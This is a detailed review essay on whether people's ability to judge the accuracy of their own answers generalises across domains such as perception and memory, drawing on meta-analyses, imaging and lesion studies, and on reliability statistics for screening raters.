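Several of these studies found that confidence carried over between domains and sensitivity did not. This may be because only confidence is a general trait, but it could also be because average confidence is far easier to measure. Seow, Fleming and Hauser (2025), in *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory*, tested 327 people on perception and memory tasks and found a split-half reliability of 0.99 for average confidence on each. With a measure that reliable, researchers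 will find almost any correlation that exists, but they could easily miss an equally strong one in sensitivity.

### Seeing and remembering

Most of the modern evidence for separate abilities comes from comparing perception with memory. Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2013) measured the area under the type 2 ROC curve for both and found no correlation between the two. They also recorded brain activity at rest. People were better at judging their own perception if activity in their anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, rose and fell with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, further back along the midline. They were better at judging their own memory if anterior prefrontal activity rose and fell with activity in the precuneus and another area of the parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain.

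Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues (2018), in *Human Metacognition Across Domains*, conducted a meta-analysis of 19 experiments from 12 papers, including Baird's study. Nine experiments compared different perceptual tasks, and their pooled correlation was 0.55 (interval 0.34 to 0.76). The other ten compared perception with memory, and their pooled correlation was only 0.09 (interval −0.02 to 0.21), which was not significantly different from zero.

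If the correlation is 0.09 and an employer hires the top half of candidates on a visual test, only 53 percent of those hired would also be in the top half on a memory test. Even at the upper end of the interval, the figure would be 57 percent.

A null result from a small sample, the kind that worried the Grenoble team, is not enough to show that two abilities are separate. In *Domain-specific and domain-general processes underlying metacognitive judgments*, Fitzgerald, Arvaneh and Dockree (2017) tested 30 people on three tasks. Participants judged whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word, whether they had seen a word before, and whether they had just pressed a button when they should have held back. All three tasks used words so that differences in material couldn't explain the results. Metacognitive accuracy did not correlate across the tasks, and the researchers inferred that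 separate brain networks support it. But in a sample of 30, a correlation has to reach 0.36 to be significant, and the third task gave participants fewer than 20 chances to make the kind of error they were supposed to notice.

The meta-analysis is harder to dismiss, because pooling ten experiments makes up for much of their small size. Rouault and colleagues warn that pooling doesn't remove the noise in each person's score, which pulls correlations towards zero. But scores on the perceptual tasks were noisy too, and they still correlated with each other at 0.55. Noise can explain the lower correlation between perception and memory only if the memory scores were considerably noisier. The intervals for the two correlations don't overlap, so the difference between them is the best evidence for separate abilities, better than the failure to find a correlation between perception and memory.

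That difference could still have other causes. Two perceptual tasks often resemble each other in ways unrelated to perception, and some comparisons with memory used tasks with different response formats. Rouault and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether people use a shared resource for domains as far apart as perception and memory.

The later, larger studies gave higher estimates, 0.28 in Grenoble and 0.60 in the study by McWilliams and colleagues. These come from hierarchical models, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.09, but they make a true correlation of zero unlikely.

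Perception and memory may also be the wrong way to divide the domains. Rouault and colleagues describe a study in which people's metacognition about sensing their own heartbeat correlated with their metacognition about sensing their own breathing, but neither correlated with their metacognition about touch, although all three are senses. In another study, metacognition about a visual task did not correlate with metacognition about a task that required reasoning and working out what other people were thinking. An employer would probably care more about this result than about results from word lists, but it is a single null result.

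### Activity in the brain

In *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018) looked for separate abilities by scanning people's brains while they rated their confidence. They recruited 30 people and analysed data from 24. In the perceptual task, participants chose the brighter of two images. In the memory task, they studied nine images and then picked the one they had seen from each of a series of pairs. Both tasks used words and abstract shapes, and participants got 77 percent right on one task and 78 percent on the other.

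On half the trials, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On the rest, the computer highlighted a number and they pressed the matching button. Comparing the two let the researchers separate brain activity related to confidence from activity related to seeing numbers and moving fingers.

The researchers then trained a computer program to tell high confidence from low confidence using the pattern of activity in a small brain region. If a program trained on either the perceptual or the memory task also worked on the other, the region must represent confidence in a similar way in both. If it worked only on the task it was trained on, the region's pattern was specific to that task.

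The program worked across tasks in the precuneus and in a region of the frontal lobe near the midline. In a region on the right side of the anterior prefrontal cortex, it worked only within each task, where it classified 62 percent of the patterns correctly, compared with 50 percent by chance. It did significantly better within tasks than across them there, so the evidence for a separate pattern doesn't rest only on the program's failure to work across tasks. Morales and colleagues suggest that this region may label a general feeling of confidence with the task it belongs to. Such a label would be useful because someone who feels unsure needs to know what she is unsure about before she can act on it.

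This is good evidence that confidence isn't a single signal in the brain, but weak evidence about whether the same people judge their own accuracy well in both domains. All 24 participants could have separate patterns for perception and memory and still rank in the same order on both. Morales and colleagues tested whether people with higher metacognitive efficiency had patterns that were easier to classify, and found no relationship that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

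The participants' efficiency scores did not correlate across the tasks either (−0.08), though with only 24 people, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.34. The researchers also fitted a hierarchical model, which gave an estimate of 0.21 and an interval from −0.36 to 0.83. This interval includes zero, which they took as further evidence that the domains were separate. But it also includes all six of the correlations from Grenoble, so it supports the general view just as well.

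*Metacognition*, a review for educational researchers, summarizes a meta-analysis of 47 imaging studies that found a similar mixture. One network was involved in confidence across decision-making and memory tasks, while other regions were specific to one or the other. But people in the decision-making tasks rated choices they had already made, and people in the memory tasks predicted what they would remember, so some of the differences between regions may reflect the kind of judgment rather than the domain.

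### Damage to the brain

Studying people with brain damage is a better way to test whether a judgment depends on a brain region than scanning, which can show only that the region is active during the judgment. Rouault and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Fleming and others that compared patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, patients with damage to the temporal lobe, and healthy people of similar age and IQ. Everyone judged which of two patches held more dots and tried to recognize words they had studied. The patients with prefrontal damage did as well as the others on the dots and were about as confident overall, but they were worse at telling which of their answers were right. On the memory task, their metacognitive efficiency was normal.

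*Metacognitive Deficiency in a Perceptual but Not a Memory Task* reports a similar pattern in patients taking methadone for drug dependence. In a comparison of 47 people, average efficiency in the visual task was 0.67 for the patients and 1.01 for the controls. In the memory task, it was 0.85 for both groups, although the patients remembered fewer words. Under a different version of the signal detection model, memory efficiency was 0.82 for the patients and 0.93 for the controls, so the patients may have had a small deficit in memory too.

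Ye and colleagues found the opposite result when they applied magnetic pulses over the precuneus, which lowered people's metacognitive efficiency for memory but not for perception. This makes it less likely that mild damage affects judgments about dots first only because they demand more from a shared process than judgments about memories do. A difference in demand alone would make it hard to explain why each can suffer without the other.

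Together, these findings are the strongest evidence that metacognition has separable parts. But the patients were tested some time after their injuries, when their brains might have reorganized, and Rouault and colleagues say a broader deficit could have been visible earlier. It is also unclear how many parts there are. Damage to the inner surface of the prefrontal cortex can impair people's sense of whether they would recognize a forgotten answer without affecting their confidence in answers they have already given. By the same logic, memory alone would involve at least two metacognitive abilities.

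Separable parts can also vary together in healthy people. An injury to one eye leaves the other intact, yet people who see well with one eye usually see well with the other. McCurdy and colleagues found that metacognitive efficiency correlated with grey matter volume in the anterior prefrontal cortex for perception and in the precuneus for memory, but people with more grey matter in one region tended to have more in the other. *Thinking about thinking* warns that correlated scores don't prove that people are using the same part of the brain.

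The neural evidence is less discouraging for an employer than it first appears, because questions about medicines and questions about welds both draw on memory. If the only division were between perception and memory, the pharmacist's metacognitive ability should carry over from medicines to welds. The argument from clues should worry her employer more, because the clues can differ from subject to subject. That argument also fits the weak correlation between metacognitive ability in nutrition and in economics in the study by Lund and colleagues, which a division between perception and memory can't explain.

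### Beliefs about one's own ability

People's beliefs about what they are good at are one source of clues that varies by subject. Hoogervorst and colleagues asked people about their abilities before and after tests of memory, vision, nutrition and socioeconomic facts. They found that confidence was general but that these beliefs changed domain by domain. After the tests, people thought less of their abilities in every domain, and the size of the drop depended on how they had done in that domain.

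The study shows that people hold separate beliefs about their ability in each domain, but not that they need a separate metacognitive ability to form each one. Supporters of separate abilities can point out that doing badly on the economics questions taught people about their economics and little about their memory. But someone with an excellent general metacognitive ability would learn the same way. If she did badly in economics and well in everything else, she would be wrong to lower her opinion of her memory.

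The timing may matter more to an employer. Hoogervorst and colleagues suggest that people start with fairly general beliefs about themselves and form more specific ones through experience with the tasks. On her first day, the pharmacist has no such experience with welding, so her 80 percent may reflect how capable she generally feels more than anything she has noticed about the cracked weld.

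## The case for partly shared abilities

A person judging whether her answer about a weld is right can consider how long she hesitated and what she knows about steel. Hesitation can be a clue on almost any question, but knowledge of steel helps with very few. People who believe in partly shared abilities think that most metacognition combines general processes with subject-specific ones. If they are right, metacognitive ability should carry over well between some tasks and badly between others, and an employer would need to know which tasks it carries over between.

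The brain scans by Morales and colleagues fit this view, since some regions represented confidence similarly in perception and memory while another represented it differently in each. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on training language models to state their confidence, calls human metacognition a hybrid for this reason. It also cites work by Lehmann and colleagues, who found both shared and specialized components across memory, perception and monitoring one's own actions.

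### Four possible architectures

Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory*, describe four ways metacognition could be organized. Under one of these, "strong" domain generality, a single process monitors every domain. Their example is Koriat's self-consistency model, in which a person judges an answer by sampling several thoughts about the question and is more confident when more of them agree. People use the same sampling process in every domain, although the thoughts they sample differ. If some people do this better than others, metacognitive efficiency should correlate between every pair of tasks, even very different ones.

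If metacognition is strictly domain-specific, each domain uses a separate process with nothing shared, so metacognitive efficiency should not correlate across domains.

"Weak" domain generality is an intermediate view in which each domain has its own process, but some of these processes use the same mechanism in certain kinds of task. For example, people might use their reaction time as a clue to whether they were right whenever they make quick choices, whether about dots or words. Efficiency should then correlate among tasks that share a mechanism, but hardly at all among other tasks. Mazancieux and colleagues think there is probably a continuum of such arrangements, from almost everything shared to almost nothing.

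Their last category, "spurious" domain generality, covers correlations that don't come from a shared metacognitive process. For example, if people in a good mood both perform better and judge their answers more accurately on every task, their metacognitive scores will correlate across domains because of their mood. First-order performance should then correlate too, and correcting for it should weaken the correlation in metacognition.

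That correction won't remove every spurious correlation. Efficiency and average confidence are independent in theory but related in practice, and average confidence carries over between domains. So a general habit of giving high confidence ratings could make efficiency appear general too.

In their review, Mazancieux and colleagues found no evidence for the strong version and concluded that the evidence favours the weak one. They also warn that correlations between people can't show which version is right, because even a single process could give someone low efficiency in one domain and high efficiency in another if it used different clues in each.

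Evidence from brain damage is ambiguous for a similar reason. Several regions might carry out the same computation, each for a different kind of material. An injury to one of them could impair judgments about dots and spare judgments about memories, even though the brain makes both in the same way.

An experiment by de Gardelle and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on differences between people. Participants made two decisions and then said which was more likely to be right. They compared a visual decision with an auditory one as precisely as they compared two decisions within the same sense, so people seem to judge confidence on a common scale across sight and hearing. When the review appeared, nobody had shown a common scale for perception and memory. This is roughly what we would expect under weak generality, but it may only mean that nobody had looked.

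### Perceptual tasks and cognitive tasks

If metacognitive ability is shared within families of tasks, researchers need enough tasks to find the families. Four tasks give only six correlations, too few to show much about families. The Grenoble data may have other weaknesses. *Multidomain Metacognitive Task Assessment*, a pilot study for a larger project, reports that a reanalysis found substantial ceiling effects, accuracy inflated by the two-option format, and missing confidence ratings.

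Ten tasks give 45 correlations, which is too many to interpret by eye. Confirmatory factor analysis tests possible explanations for them. A researcher first proposes which unobserved abilities, called factors, influence which scores. Software then estimates how strongly each score depends on its factor (the loading) and measures how closely the model reproduces the correlations in the data. The researcher then compares this fit with that of rival models.

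In the simplest models, two tasks that depend on the same factor should correlate at the product of their loadings. If they depend on different factors, that product is multiplied by the correlation between the factors. Suppose every loading is 0.6 and, where there are two related factors, they correlate at 0.5. The models then predict these correlations:

| Model | Two visual tasks | Two reasoning tasks | One of each |
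|---|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Two unrelated factors | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Two related factors | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

A model with more factors can nearly always fit a little better, so researchers prefer it only if the improvement is worth the extra complexity. In *Evaluating Early Precursors of Academic Skills*, a study outside metacognition, preschool children did eight tasks on a touchscreen. The researchers compared a model with one general factor to a model with separate but related factors for literacy and numeracy. Splitting the factor reduced the chi-squared statistic, which measures misfit, only from 23.08 to 22.62, so they kept the single factor.

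Audrey Mazancieux, Katarzyna Hat and three colleagues used this method on metacognition in *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities*. They analysed ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with samples of 253 to 547 adults. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at correlations among a handful of tasks and had not tested more complex models of generality. Mazancieux and colleagues found weak domain generality, with one metacognitive module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive tasks. They describe a "fixed pattern" of correlations across tasks for both bias and efficiency. As in earlier studies, the correlations in efficiency were higher in a hierarchical model.

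This is the most direct evidence so far for families of tasks, and the samples are large for this field. But a factor summarizes correlations and needn't correspond to a mechanism in the mind, although the word "module" suggests one. Scores on cognitive tasks might correlate only because the tasks all reward patience or intelligence.

Judging one's own uncertainty about personal preferences may draw on another family of partly shared abilities. In *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making*, participants chose between money now and money later, and between safe options and lotteries. These choices have no correct answers, so the researchers used a model to estimate how noisy people's sense of their own uncertainty was. This measure correlated at 0.58 across the two tasks (interval 0.29 to 0.80), even though people who often chose the lottery were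 not significantly more or less likely to take the immediate money.

Other attempts to find families of domains have been less successful. *Metacognitive Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source* tested whether domains group by whether a person's information comes from inside, as in memory, or outside, as in vision. It found no such grouping across visual, memory, motor and visuomotor tasks, though only 19 people took part in the comparison. An experiment by Arbuzova and colleagues found that metacognitive sensitivity correlated between a visual task and a movement task, but not between two tasks about different aspects of movement. Most people would also put nutrition and economics in the same family, but that pair had the lowest correlation in *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*.

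### One system with several weaknesses

Shekhar and Rahnev (2021) argue in *Sources of Metacognitive Inefficiency* that metacognition fails for several reasons and that different tasks expose different ones. This explanation doesn't need families, because two tasks could have weakly correlated efficiency scores even if people used the same system to judge their performance on both.

Mazancieux and colleagues review some of the many ways psychologists have found to mislead people about their own answers. People expect to remember words in large type better than words in small type, but they don't. A picture that has high contrast or stays on the screen longer may make people more confident, even if added noise cancels out the advantage. On general knowledge questions, people feel surer of answers that come to mind easily, including wrong ones.

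Someone may be prone to one of these errors and not the others. A person misled by contrast will lose efficiency on a visual task in which contrast varies, but not on a history quiz. Someone else may trust every name that comes to mind quickly and show the opposite pattern. Neither pattern requires separate metacognitive systems for pictures and history.

The format of a task can matter in the same way. In *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, Lee and colleagues reported the correlation between vision and memory for two-option tasks, but it didn't seem to hold for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a word had been on a list. Deciding that something is absent may pose difficulties that choosing between two options doesn't.

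A small calculation gives an idea of how different the weaknesses exposed by two tasks would have to be. Suppose people have two weaknesses that are unrelated and vary equally from person to person. A dots task exposes the first weakness k times as strongly as the second, and a memory task does the reverse. The correlation between people's scores is then:

correlation = 2k / (1 + k²)

If k is 3, the correlation is still 0.6. It falls to 0.2 only when k reaches 10, at which point the tasks have almost no weakness in common. Noise lowers the correlation further. If half the variation in each score is noise, a correlation of 0.6 shrinks to 0.3, which is about what Lee and colleagues found. So the argument can explain modest correlations quite easily. It explains correlations near zero less well, unless the scores are very noisy or the tasks expose almost entirely different weaknesses.

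The argument is also hard to test, because whenever two tasks fail to correlate, someone can propose a weakness that only one of them exposes. A fair test would measure a weakness separately, such as how much contrast inflates a person's confidence, and then use it to predict which tasks she will judge badly. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest a related approach, which is to make the same change to a perceptual task and a memory task and see whether confidence responds in the same way. At the time of their review, no single study had done this.

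### Experience and belief

In *Are the Contributions of Processing Experience and Prior Beliefs to Confidence Ratings*, Hu, Yang and Luo (2022) separate two ingredients of a confidence rating. One is a person's experience with the particular item, such as how familiar a word feels. The other is her belief about how good she is at the task as a whole. Their model combines the two by Bayes' rule and estimates the weight each person gives to experience:

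P_exp = 1 / (1 + σ²)

Here σ is how loosely the person thinks her experience is related to the real strength of her memory or perception. P_exp is the weight she gives that experience, and her general belief gets the rest. P_exp is 0.8 if σ is 0.5, and 0.2 if σ is 2.

Suppose two people begin a memory test believing they are average at it, and both find one word very familiar, two standard deviations above the average. The model in effect takes a weighted average of belief and experience, with P_exp as the weight on experience. The person with a P_exp of 0.8 infers that her memory of the word is 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the person with a P_exp of 0.2 infers only 0.4. Over a whole test, the first person's ratings will vary much more from word to word than the second person's, which will stay close to one level.

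Hu and colleagues ran three online experiments with 68 people in each. Every task had 200 two-choice trials, and participants rated their confidence on a six-point scale. In one task of the first experiment, participants judged which of two rectangles had the larger blue area, and in the other they had to recognize words they had studied. The second experiment used circles of dots and a harder version of the word task. The third paired the rectangle task with the dot task, so both were visual. The researchers then reanalysed six published experiments, including the one from Grenoble.

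| Tasks | Correlation in meta-d'/d' | Correlation in P_exp |
|---|---|---|
| Colours and words | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Dots and words | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Colours and dots | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Six published experiments | 0.13 | 0.45 |

The difference between the two columns was significant in the combined analysis and in every experiment except the first. In the combined analysis, the interval for P_exp was 0.36 to 0.54 and the interval for efficiency was 0.01 to 0.25. Hu and colleagues conclude that people combine experience and belief in a similar way across domains, and that efficiency correlates less because it also depends on how good the clues are in each task.

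The results from the two visual tasks don't fit well with the idea of a perceptual family. Performance on the colour and dot tasks correlated at 0.29, but metacognitive efficiency did not correlate reliably. Hu and colleagues suggest that people use different clues to compare areas than to compare numbers of dots. Their hierarchical estimate of the correlation in efficiency was 0.02, but the interval ran from −0.47 to 0.52, so the experiment can't rule out a correlation as large as we would expect within a perceptual family.

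Some of the low figures for efficiency come from the method. Hu and colleagues estimated each person's efficiency separately, and they caution that a hierarchical model might be more accurate. In the second experiment, several people hardly remembered the words, and dividing by a d' close to zero gave them extreme scores. The difference between P_exp and efficiency remained when they used a rank correlation, which reduces the influence of such scores.

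A more serious problem for an employer is that a high P_exp doesn't make someone's confidence accurate, because a person can rely heavily on her experience of each item even when that experience is misleading. P_exp also affects how widely a person's ratings vary, so its correlation across tasks may partly reflect a habit of using the whole scale or only a small part of it.

Response time could explain part of what carries over. In a further analysis, speed affected confidence more in people with a higher P_exp, and the size of this effect correlated between perception and memory. Mazancieux and colleagues also single out response time as a promising basis for a general process, because every decision takes time. But speed is useful only where quick answers tend to be right. An engineer may answer quickly about a weld because of long experience, while the pharmacist may answer quickly because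 she is relying on the first thing she read.

### From one reasoning task to another

Suppose the pharmacist's employer replaces the medicine quiz with logic puzzles and again records her confidence. Her job will be to check whether an AI system's step-by-step explanations follow from their premises.

If cognitive tasks form a family, a rater's metacognitive ability should partly carry over from the puzzles to the explanations, because both involve reasoning. With the made-up loadings of 0.6, the correlation between metacognitive ability on the two tasks would be 0.36. If an employer hired people from the top half at judging their puzzle answers, 62 percent of them would also be in the top half at judging their answers about the explanations. Choosing a test from the right family would help only a little, since the figure for a visual test would be 56 percent.

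On Shekhar and Rahnev's account, whether the two tasks mislead people in the same way matters more than whether both involve reasoning. A puzzle with a tempting wrong answer shows whether the pharmacist becomes suspicious when an answer comes too easily. That suspicion should help her with a smoothly written explanation that contains a mistake. The puzzle won't show whether she stays confident after losing track of a fifteen-step argument. An employer who knew how raters usually go wrong on the job could choose puzzles that expose the same weaknesses.

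Hu's results suggest that her way of rating would carry over better than her accuracy in rating. If she judges each puzzle by how it felt to solve, she will probably judge each explanation by how it felt to check. Her ratings will vary between explanations and so look informative, but the high ratings will tend to fall on her correct verdicts only if she is more likely to be right about explanations that feel easy to check.

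If the generality is spurious, a rater's good score may reflect alertness or effort on the day of the test. It would then predict her work only while she stays equally alert, and an employer can't assume she will after three months of checking explanations.

Psychologists similarly once hoped that how accurately eyewitnesses assessed their own general knowledge might help to interpret how they assessed their memory of an event. Mazancieux and colleagues report that early research found no robust relationship between the two, and that interest in the approach has since faded.

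## Why studies report different correlations

Reported correlations between metacognitive efficiency in vision and in memory range from almost zero to 0.60. Researchers who favor a general metacognitive ability argue that noisy scores have hidden it. Those who favor separate abilities can reply that the high correlations come from statistical corrections, or from habits people have when using any rating scale.

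### How noise lowers a correlation

Noise in people's scores pulls the correlation between two tests towards zero, an effect called attenuation. If the noise in one test is unrelated to the noise in the other, its size depends only on the reliability of the two scores:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

Suppose people's metacognitive abilities in two domains correlate at 0.5. If one team uses tests that each have a reliability of 0.4, the scores will correlate at only 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.4), or 0.2. If another team gives the same people longer tests, with reliabilities of 0.9, the scores will correlate at 0.45. The first team would need nearly 200 participants for an 80 percent chance of a significant result, and the second fewer than 40.

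The formula also limits how much of the difference between studies can be due to noise. In the meta-analysis by Rouault and colleagues, perceptual tasks correlated with each other at 0.55, so the perceptual scores must typically have had a reliability of at least 0.55. Perception and memory correlated at 0.09. If the true correlation were 0.28, the hierarchical estimate from Grenoble, noise could reduce it to 0.09 only if the memory scores had a reliability of 0.19 or less, which is low but possible for a short test. If the true correlation were 0.60, as in the online game by McWilliams and colleagues, the memory scores would need a reliability of 0.04 or less, meaning they were almost pure noise.

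### Two estimates from the Grenoble data

Mazancieux and colleagues fitted the hierarchical model and also calculated each person's efficiency on each task separately, then correlated the results. They left out of this second analysis nine people who were close to guessing on at least one task.

| Pair of tasks | Hierarchical model | Individual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dots and general knowledge | 0.69 | 0.21 |
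| Dots and letters-and-digits | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Word pairs and letters-and-digits | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| General knowledge and letters-and-digits | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Word pairs and dots | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The individual scores for word pairs and dots correlate at 0.10, almost the same as the 0.09 in the meta-analysis. Scored this way, the Grenoble data look much like the data used to argue for separate abilities.

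A plain correlation treats each person's efficiency score as exact, while the hierarchical model allows for how much chance affects it. For example, someone who makes four mistakes in 40 trials may happen to feel unsure about three of them or only one, and her score will be very different in the two cases. Fleming tested the hierarchical model on 100 simulated people whose efficiencies on two tasks correlated at 0.6, and the model's 95 percent interval included that value.

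Attenuation can explain the gap between the columns if the scores were unreliable enough. For dots and general knowledge, the typical reliability would have to be about 0.30 (0.21 divided by 0.69). Across the six pairs, the required reliability would range from 0.12 to 0.41. These values are plausible for 40 trials, since Rahnev found an average correlation of 0.42 between scores from odd and even trials with 50 trials.

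Mazancieux and colleagues also simulated data using the correlations they had estimated. With 40 trials per task, the hierarchical model came closer to the true correlations than the individual scores did, but with 400 trials it no longer had this advantage. This supports the idea that the short tests lowered the correlations between individual scores. But the simulated people followed the model's assumptions, and real people may not. Repeating the experiment with 400 trials per task would be a better check, because the two methods should then roughly agree.

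A hierarchical model can't make up for a lack of data. *A hierarchy of metacognitive capacities* (Bavard, McWilliams and colleagues, 2025) tested 52 people on memory and visual tasks much like those in the online game. It found no significant correlation in efficiency and took this as support for separate abilities. However, the interval for that correlation ran from −0.84 to 0.75, so it rules out very little and includes the 0.60 from the game. In the same people, overconfidence correlated at 0.69 across the tasks.

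### What a screener sees

The hierarchical figure of 0.69 is the correlation between two underlying abilities, but an employer has to hire on a noisy score. Suppose candidates take a 40-question test of general knowledge, and their efficiency scores have a reliability of 0.30. If the abilities correlate at 0.69, the scores will correlate with ability in the new domain at 0.69 × √0.30, or 0.38. If an employer hires the top half of candidates on this score, 62 percent of those hired will also be in the top half for ability in the new domain. With a perfectly reliable test, 74 percent would be.

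The calculation includes only one reliability because the employer cares about how well the rater judges her answers in the new domain, even if nobody measures that precisely. An employer who checks the hiring test against another 40-question test will see a correlation of about 0.21 and may underestimate how useful the hiring test is.

Hierarchical scoring doesn't help much with choosing between candidates. It pulls uncertain scores towards the average, but if everyone takes the same test, all the scores move by similar amounts and the ranking changes very little. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) compared hierarchical and ordinary scores in the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with confidence ratings. Hierarchical scores from half of each person's trials predicted scores from the other half about as well as ordinary scores did.

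### The same person on another day

An employer also needs a candidate's score to stay stable between the test and the work. Comparing odd and even trials from one session can't show whether a score is stable over time. Rahnev assessed both split-half and test-retest reliability for 17 measures of metacognition. For meta-d'/d', the split-half correlation averaged 0.85 across three data sets, with 100 trials in each half.

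Only one data set was suitable for comparing scores across days. Its 70 participants judged whether a grid held more Xs or Os, 500 times a day for six days. Rahnev measured the agreement between days' scores with an intraclass correlation, which also counts a general rise or fall in scores as disagreement. The square root of this correlation approximates how strongly people's scores on a single day correlate with their stable ability.

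| Trials per day | Agreement between days, meta-d'/d' | Correlation with stable ability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 400 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

One possible explanation is that people's metacognitive ability changes from day to day, but ordinary noise is probably a bigger problem than the figure of 0.85 suggests. Agreement between days nearly doubled between 100 and 400 trials, and it would hardly have improved if 100 trials already measured a day's ability well. The average split-half figure over the 17 measures also rose surprisingly fast, from 0.42 with 50 trials to 0.86 with 100, whereas the standard formula for doubling the length of a test predicts 0.60.

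Guggenmos found lower split-half correlations for meta-d'/d' across many experiments, at 0.6 or less with fewer than 400 trials. Rahnev attributes the difference to experiments that mixed several conditions.

The pharmacist's chances look worse with these figures. The earlier estimate of predictive validity, 0.2, assumed that her test score correlated at 0.7 with her stable ability, which is higher than the correlation found even with 400 trials. With 100 trials, the estimate falls to 0.48 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.13, and 54 percent of those hired from the top half of test scores would be in the top half on the job. Rahnev recommends at least 400 trials for research on differences between people, which would take a candidate more than three hours at half a minute per question.

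These estimates are rough because they come from one visual task, with tests days apart. A gap of several weeks could lower agreement further. Kelemen and colleagues similarly found that the accuracy of people's judgments about their memory was inconsistent after one week. Rahnev suggests that low test-retest reliability may also explain why earlier researchers failed to find correlations between domains.

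Some simpler measures are reliable, but all the uncorrected measures depend strongly on first-order performance. With 400 trials, meta-d' on its own had a reliability of 0.71 between days, and the difference between a person's average confidence when right and when wrong had a reliability of 0.75. However, the five uncorrected measures that Rahnev tested rose by between 1.3 and 3 standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest conditions. Performance was also stable, with a reliability of 0.84, so these measures may be reliable mainly because they partly measure performance. An employer who used one to test the pharmacist might mostly be measuring her knowledge of medicines, which wouldn't help her with welds.

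The difficulty of the test also affects the correlation. In simulations by Guggenmos, scores from two sessions of 400 to 600 trials correlated at about 0.4 when accuracy was 60 percent, and about 0.8 when it was 80 percent. Near chance, people guess so often that their confidence is a poor measure of their metacognition. On a very easy test, they make too few mistakes for a reliable score. Guggenmos also found an average reliability of 0.83 in experiments where people gave their answer and confidence in a single response, compared with 0.51 where they gave them one after the other. Other features of these experiments may have contributed to that difference, but it suggests that two studies of the same ability could report quite different correlations just because one used a better response format.

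### Choosing between two options and answering yes or no

The question format may also matter. McCurdy and colleagues found a correlation between metacognitive ability in vision and in memory, while Baird and colleagues did not. McCurdy's participants chose between two options on both tasks. Baird's did so on the visual task, but on the memory task they saw one word at a time and said whether it was old or new.

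In *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, Lee and colleagues tested whether this explained the disagreement. They ran three online experiments, each with 100 recruits and 120 trials per task. Every task used clusters of circles. In the visual task, participants judged the average size of the circles, and in the memory task they tried to recognize patterns they had studied. The program adjusted the difficulty to keep participants near 75 percent correct.

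| Visual task | Memory task | People analysed | Correlation in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | Two options | 96 | 0.31 |
| Two options | Yes or no | 93 | 0.07 |
| Yes or no | Yes or no | 94 | 0.09 |

The first two experiments reproduced the disagreement. Using yes-or-no questions for both tasks did not restore the correlation, so the mismatch in format was not the cause. Lee and colleagues concluded that the yes-or-no questions were the problem, and suspected the "no" answers in particular. Someone who says she has seen a pattern before can consider how familiar it feels, but if she says she hasn't, she must judge how strong the lack of familiarity is as evidence. In the second experiment, average meta-d' on the memory task was 1.51 after "yes" and 0.99 after "no".

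The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The drop from 0.31 to 0.07 was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. In the third experiment, meta-d' correlated across tasks at 0.24 after "yes" answers and 0.15 after "no" answers. Only the first correlation was significant, but the two are close, and meta-d' doesn't correct for performance.

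Question format could explain several of the null results, because Fitzgerald and colleagues also used yes-or-no memory questions. But Morales and colleagues found no correlation even though they used two options for both tasks, so format can't explain their result. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the sample of 24 people, which would have had only a 22 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25.

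A hiring test should therefore probably use the same format as the work. Choosing the better of two explanations for a cracked weld is a two-option task, while checking one explanation for errors is closer to a yes-or-no task. "No errors" may be an especially hard answer to judge.

### What could make a correlation too high

Noise usually lowers correlations, but anything that affects people's scores on both tasks in the same way can raise them. First-order performance is the most obvious candidate. Suppose half the variation in a metacognition measure that isn't corrected for performance comes from performance, and performance correlates at 0.25 between two tasks. The measure will then correlate at about 0.12 between the tasks even if people's metacognitive efficiencies are unrelated.

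Meta-d'/d' removes most of this effect, though it tends to overcorrect. Guggenmos found that the ratio fell as performance rose, and that the hierarchical version fell more than twice as steeply. People who are good at both tasks may therefore get slightly low ratios on both, which would produce a positive correlation. But if performance were the only link between the two ratios, they could not correlate more strongly than performance on the two tasks does. In Grenoble, performance correlated at no more than 0.25 between any two tasks, which is too low to explain hierarchical estimates of 0.65 and 0.69 for the correlation between ratios, even allowing for noise.

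Habits in using the rating scale are harder to rule out. Rahnev tested their effect by taking one set of ratings and merging either the two lowest levels or the two highest. Merging the highest levels made people look more confident and raised meta-d'/d' by about 0.27 standard deviations. So people who generally give high ratings may get slightly higher efficiency scores on every task. This could matter more in the online game, where average confidence correlated at 0.81 between tasks, than in Grenoble, where the correlation never exceeded 0.39.

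The wording of the confidence scale may add to the effect. Mazancieux and colleagues told participants that 0 percent confidence meant a guess, but a guess between two options has a 50 percent chance of being right. Anyone who took 0 percent to mean "certainly wrong" would probably have done so on all four tasks.

But a shared scale isn't enough to produce a high correlation, as the results from the nutrition and economics quizzes suggested. In Lee's third experiment, both tasks used the same four-point scale, circles and yes-or-no questions, yet the correlation in efficiency between them was only 0.09.

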